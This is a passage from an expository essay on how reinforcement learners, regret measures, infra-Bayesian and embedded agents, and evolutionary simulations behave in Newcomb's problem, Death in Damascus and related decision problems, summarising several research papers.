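The learner ends up doing what CDT recommends, but EDT would recommend the same act to an agent that knew $p$, because given $p$, the act provides no further evidence about what is in the box.

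If the predictor can foresee the draw, one-boxing may pay more. Say the predictor is right about the act itself with probability $R$. By averaging the payoffs that followed each act, the learner estimates the same conditional expectations that EDT uses, without assuming anything about evidence or causes. It therefore comes to take one box whenever $R$ exceeds EDT's threshold of 0.5005. Randomising doesn't help it tell causes from symptoms. A randomised trial normally reveals causes because the draw is uncorrelated with other influences on the outcome, but here the draw is correlated with the forecast.

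Against the copying predictor, which looks only at the previous choice, a simple learner again goes wrong. If it keeps one estimate per act and one-boxes with probability $p$, independently each round, it finds a full box with probability $p$ whatever it does now, so two-boxing earns K more on average. To learn the value of one-boxing, it has to keep separate estimates for rounds that follow one-boxing and rounds that follow two-boxing, and credit each act with the discounted payoffs of later rounds. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does both if the previous act is part of what it observes. With a discount factor of 0.9, its estimates approach these values.

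| Previous choice | Value of taking one box now | Value of taking both now |
|---|---|---|
| One box, so the opaque box is full | $10,000,000 | $9,101,000 |
| Both boxes, so the opaque box is empty | $9,000,000 | $8,101,000 |

In each row, one-boxing is worth $899,000 more than two-boxing, which is $\delta M - K$. The learner now one-boxes because of its act's effect on the next box, as a patient causal reasoner would. Crediting later payoffs would not have been enough without the memory, because a learner with one estimate per act would add the same future value to both acts.

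### Where learning can stop

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose payoffs depend on their policy as well as their actions. In one example, a self-driving car is tested by having it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, and careful driving seems worth the extra travel time because it prevents accidents. But once many careful cars are on the road, drivers learn that the cars are timid and cut in front of them. Journeys then take much longer than the trial suggested, and some of the safety benefit is lost.

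The paper's policies give the probability of each act in each situation. Let $q_\pi(a)$ be the average payoff of act $a$ while the learner follows policy $\pi$. The policy is ratifiable if every act it sometimes takes is at least as good as any other, given that policy:

$$\pi(a) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad q_\pi(a) = \max_b q_\pi(b).$$

Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner, which chooses by estimating the value of each act, can converge only to a ratifiable policy. The proof assumes that in the long run the learner almost always chooses an act with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Common algorithms satisfy the second assumption if they keep trying every act, adjust their estimates at suitable rates, and face payoffs that change continuously with the policy. If the learner seemed to be settling on a policy that wasn't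 ratifiable, it would eventually estimate that another act was better and move away from that policy.

Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a requirement on rational choice. Here it describes where a learner can stop, but it does not guarantee a good result. The table also includes Death in Damascus, in which the traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and nothing otherwise. Another added game is a coordination game against an opponent who follows the same policy as the learner. Each player gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ.

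| Problem | Ratifiable policies | Average payoff | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that reads p | Always take both boxes | K | M |
| Death in Damascus | Choose each city half the time | 5 | 5 |
| Coordination game | Always choose a | 2 | 2 |
| Coordination game | Always choose b | 1 | 2 |
| Coordination game | Choose a one time in three | 2/3 | 2 |

A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies than one that keeps exploring. Bell and colleagues show that it must still be indifferent between the acts it keeps taking, but it may be wrong about the value of acts it has given up. One-boxing every time satisfies this weaker condition. A learner that starts by one-boxing and never tries anything else will keep collecting a million dollars a round because it never learns about the extra thousand dollars from taking both boxes.

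#### Learners that never settle

Every problem of this kind with continuous payoffs has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. An $\varepsilon$-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimated payoff, except in a small share $\varepsilon$ of rounds, when it tries something else. If it usually stays in Damascus, Death usually waits there, so the learner usually survives its occasional trips to Aleppo. Its estimate for Aleppo rises until the learner prefers Aleppo, and then Death usually waits there instead. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which this learner never does.

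A softmax learner can mix acts, since it gives every act some probability and favours those with higher estimates more strongly over time. Bell and colleagues devised a three-act problem on which this learner also fails. The problem's only ratifiable policy chooses each act a third of the time, but whenever the learner gets close to that mixture, the payoffs move its policy away again. They prove that its policy almost surely does not converge.

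Learners can sometimes converge when the solution is a mixed policy. In a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if their preference for the highest-valued action strengthened slowly enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds, both kinds of learner kept cycling. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these learners can't converge in this game.

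A learner that never settles may still take one act nearly all the time, and in Newcomb's problem that act can be one-boxing. For example, an $\varepsilon$-greedy learner with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ might estimate each act's value by its average payoff so far. For simplicity, assume that every payoff equals its expected value. While one-boxing has the higher estimate, the predictor reads the learner's probability of one-boxing as $p = 0.99$. One-boxing then pays $990,000, and the occasional experiment with two-boxing pays $991,000. Eventually the estimate for two-boxing becomes higher, and the learner switches. The predictor now reads $p = 0.01$, so two-boxing pays only $11,000. That single payoff cancels the gains from about 979 experiments, and the learner returns to one-boxing.

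At one experiment per hundred rounds, the next switch is about 98,000 rounds away, so the learner takes one box about 99% of the time. If it had started out preferring both boxes, one-boxing would have paid it $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so it would have had no reason to change. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the one-boxing learner keeps switching and so never converges. But it means that "learning favours two-boxing" correctly describes the payoffs at a given policy, though not always what a learner ends up doing.

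#### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of acts directly, in whichever direction seems to raise average payoff. Bell and colleagues left them for later work, but in Newcomb's problem a standard version makes the same mistake. Average earnings are $pM + (1-p)K$, so raising $p$ increases them at a rate of $M - K$. The standard calculation holds each act's payoff fixed while $p$ changes, and gives a rate of

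$$pM - (pM + K) = -K.$$

The method therefore lowers $p$, although raising it would be worth 999 times as much as lowering it appears to be.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) tests learners in environments that simulate them. In one, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. Pushing it earns 1 and not pushing it loses 1. In a room without a button, the environment simulates what the learner would do if there were one. The learner loses 1 if the simulated learner pushes the button and earns 1 if it doesn't. Always pushing averages −0.5 per turn, and never pushing averages +0.5.

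Over 100,000 steps, four standard algorithms averaged between −0.50 (A2C) and −0.24 (PPO), so the worst and best results both came from policy-gradient methods. Pushing the button is worthwhile in every room that has one, just as taking the thousand dollars is always worthwhile, but an agent disposed to push it loses more in the other rooms than it gains. A learner could discover this by never pushing the button for a long stretch, always pushing it for another, and comparing the totals.

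### External regret and policy regret

Learning theorists often judge an algorithm by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by following some simpler rule. When an opponent responds to the learner, regret depends on whether the comparison includes how the opponent would have responded to the simpler rule. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argued in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the usual definition leaves this out.

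Write $u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ for the payoff in round $t$, which may depend on every act so far. External regret compares the learner's earnings with those from always taking the best single act $a$, but keeps the history that the opponent responded to:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

Policy regret changes the history as well, so the opponent responds to $a$ from the start:

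$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a, \dots, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

Against the copying predictor, the two measures rank the learner's options in opposite order. The table covers a hundred rounds without discounting, starting with an empty box.

| What the learner does | Earnings | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes both boxes | $100,000 | 0 | $98,900,000 |
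| Always takes one box | $99,000,000 | $100,000 | 0 |

To calculate external regret, we suppose that the learner acted differently in each round but keep the contents of every box fixed. A causal reasoner would judge its acts this way if it faced only single plays, or if it overlooked its influence on later boxes. Policy regret includes that influence, as a patient causal reasoner should. Neither measure adds EDT's further reason to one-box, because this predictor bases its forecasts only on past acts.

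Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can keep its external regret low by making the alternatives look bad. A learner that always takes both boxes does this, because its choices keep the opaque boxes empty and one-boxing therefore never seems to have been worth trying.

Low policy regret isn't always achievable. Suppose an opponent sets all later payoffs based on the learner's first act. The learner can't know in advance which act the opponent will punish, and it can't recover after one mistake. Arora and colleagues use an opponent like this to prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

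If the opponent's memory is limited, repeating each act solves the problem. In Arora and colleagues' method, the learner repeats one act for a block of rounds and records only the block's average payoff. Against the copying predictor, with blocks of 100 rounds, a block of one-boxing averages at least $990,000, since only the first round's box can be empty. A block of two-boxing averages at most $11,000. Even a learner with one estimate per act will therefore choose one box. With two or more fixed options, this method can keep policy regret from growing faster than about $T^{2/3}$, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

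Blocks should also help against the predictor that reads $p$. Once the learner has committed to an act for the next hundred rounds, the predictor reads a probability of 1 or 0 in every round except perhaps the first, so its forecast matches the act and the learner is in effect comparing policies.

Reducing one kind of regret can increase the other. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some problems any sequence of acts with low external regret has high policy regret, and any sequence with low policy regret has high external regret. In the paper's example, a learner earns nothing in a round if its previous two acts differed. If they were the same, it earns ½ for repeating the act and 1 for changing. Repeating one act forever is the best plan, but it has high external regret because in every round a single change would have earned twice as much.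 The copying predictor creates the same conflict with a memory of only one round.

The conflict disappears when both players use algorithms with low external regret that respond only gradually to recent acts. Neither player can gain much by briefly changing its behaviour, because the other will barely react. Two such learners still won't reach cooperation in Lewis's dilemma, though. Declining the thousand adds K to external regret each time, so both must end up taking it in nearly every round. Their policy regret is low because the theorem covers only short departures, which give the partner too little time to become more cooperative.

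### Learners that compare policies or predict themselves

Bell and colleagues suggest estimating the value of whole policies instead of single acts. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, an approach to uncertainty in which an agent can consider several models of the world without assigning them probabilities. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value.

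In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 dollar and the opaque box 10 or nothing. The agent compares policies that one-box with different probabilities $p$. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ forecasts one-boxing with probability

$$p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha).$$

Each policy's average payoff is ten times this probability plus $1-p$, so raising $p$ increases the payoff when $10(2\alpha - 1) > 1$, or $\alpha > 0.55$. The agent one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it, which maximises its earnings. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

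But the agent learned nothing in these tests, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. No uncertainty seems to be left for a worst case to cover, either. If so, the result comes from comparing policies by their expected payoffs, and 0.55 is EDT's threshold for these amounts. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes for the right reason, while EDT misrepresents the causal structure, but that is a philosophical claim that the simulation can't test.

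Their experiments on learning involve no predictor. In one, the better-paying of two options may carry a small risk of losing 1,000. When the risk was almost always present but ordinary Bayesian learners started out nearly sure that it wasn't, about 65% of their runs ended in such a loss, compared with 4% of the infra-Bayesian agent's runs. When the risk was rare and the Bayesian learners expected this, their median regret was below 2, while the more cautious infra-Bayesian agent's was about 40. It has yet to be shown that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn to one-box when it doesn't already know how the predictor works.

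*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a different kind of agent, which predicts its own acts as well as what it will observe. Its hypotheses describe whole universes that contain it. If it thinks another agent works in a similar way, its own act is evidence about what the other will do. It therefore reasons as EDT recommends, and can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

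Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents eventually play approximately a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. The proof requires each agent's hypotheses to include the true universe, which is hard to arrange because that universe contains other agents that are modelling the agent in turn. Meulemans and colleagues meet this requirement with an idealised agent that considers every computable universe and gives simpler ones more weight. This agent starts out expecting others to resemble it, because a universe with similar agents takes less information to describe.

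No real computer could run this agent exactly. Long experience also tests some of its beliefs better than others. If the agent and its copy always cooperate, the agent will learn to predict that the copy cooperates, but it will never see what the copy does when the agent defects. Its belief about that case still comes mainly from its starting assumptions, and the agent needs that belief to compare cooperating with defecting under EDT.

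### Evolution in place of learning

Selection can favour one-boxers even when no individual learns anything. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match predictors with people whose choices they predict, drawn from two separate populations. Some people take their own predictability into account when calculating expected values, and one-box, while the rest ignore it and two-box. Predictors can observe which type a person is. Given that people are predictable, evolution favours the one-boxers, and in the 2003 version Albert and Heiner use a causal analysis to show that this requires no unusual assumptions about causation.

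A causal theorist can accept this result, just as he could accept that Gauthier's players did better as constrained maximisers. Selection acts on types according to their average payoffs, so the result doesn't show that someone whose type the predictor has already observed gains by leaving the thousand dollars.

The same reply applies to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020). Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure operates, including in a copy of the agent or a predictor's model of it. Topper simulated 10,000 agents who met at random in a prisoner's dilemma. A third always cooperated, a third always defected, as CDT recommends in a single play, and a third followed FDT. Each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time.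 Agents scored 7 each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 1.

The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal identified the opponent as another FDT agent. In the first generation, they could expect 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and over 750 generations they took over the population. When the signal was right at most 60% of the time, they always defected and had no advantage. When defectors started as a large majority, the FDT agents took over only if occasional mutations changed some agents' types.

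Topper also tested Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, one holding 1,000 and the other either 10,000 or nothing, and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT agents took only the 10,000 when they could see it, and averaged 9,910. CDT agents took both boxes and averaged 1,100. FDT spread so quickly that, with mutations, it took over even a population that began with only CDT agents.

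These agents have fixed types and don't learn. They play many rounds in each generation but don't remember earlier encounters, so repetition affects only which types multiply. Topper left out EDT, which also recommends taking both boxes when their contents are visible. The dilemma simulation has no type that gives off FDT's signal and then defects. Such impostors would exploit FDT agents misled by the signal, and the simulation can't show whether FDT would still take over if impostors could enter the population.
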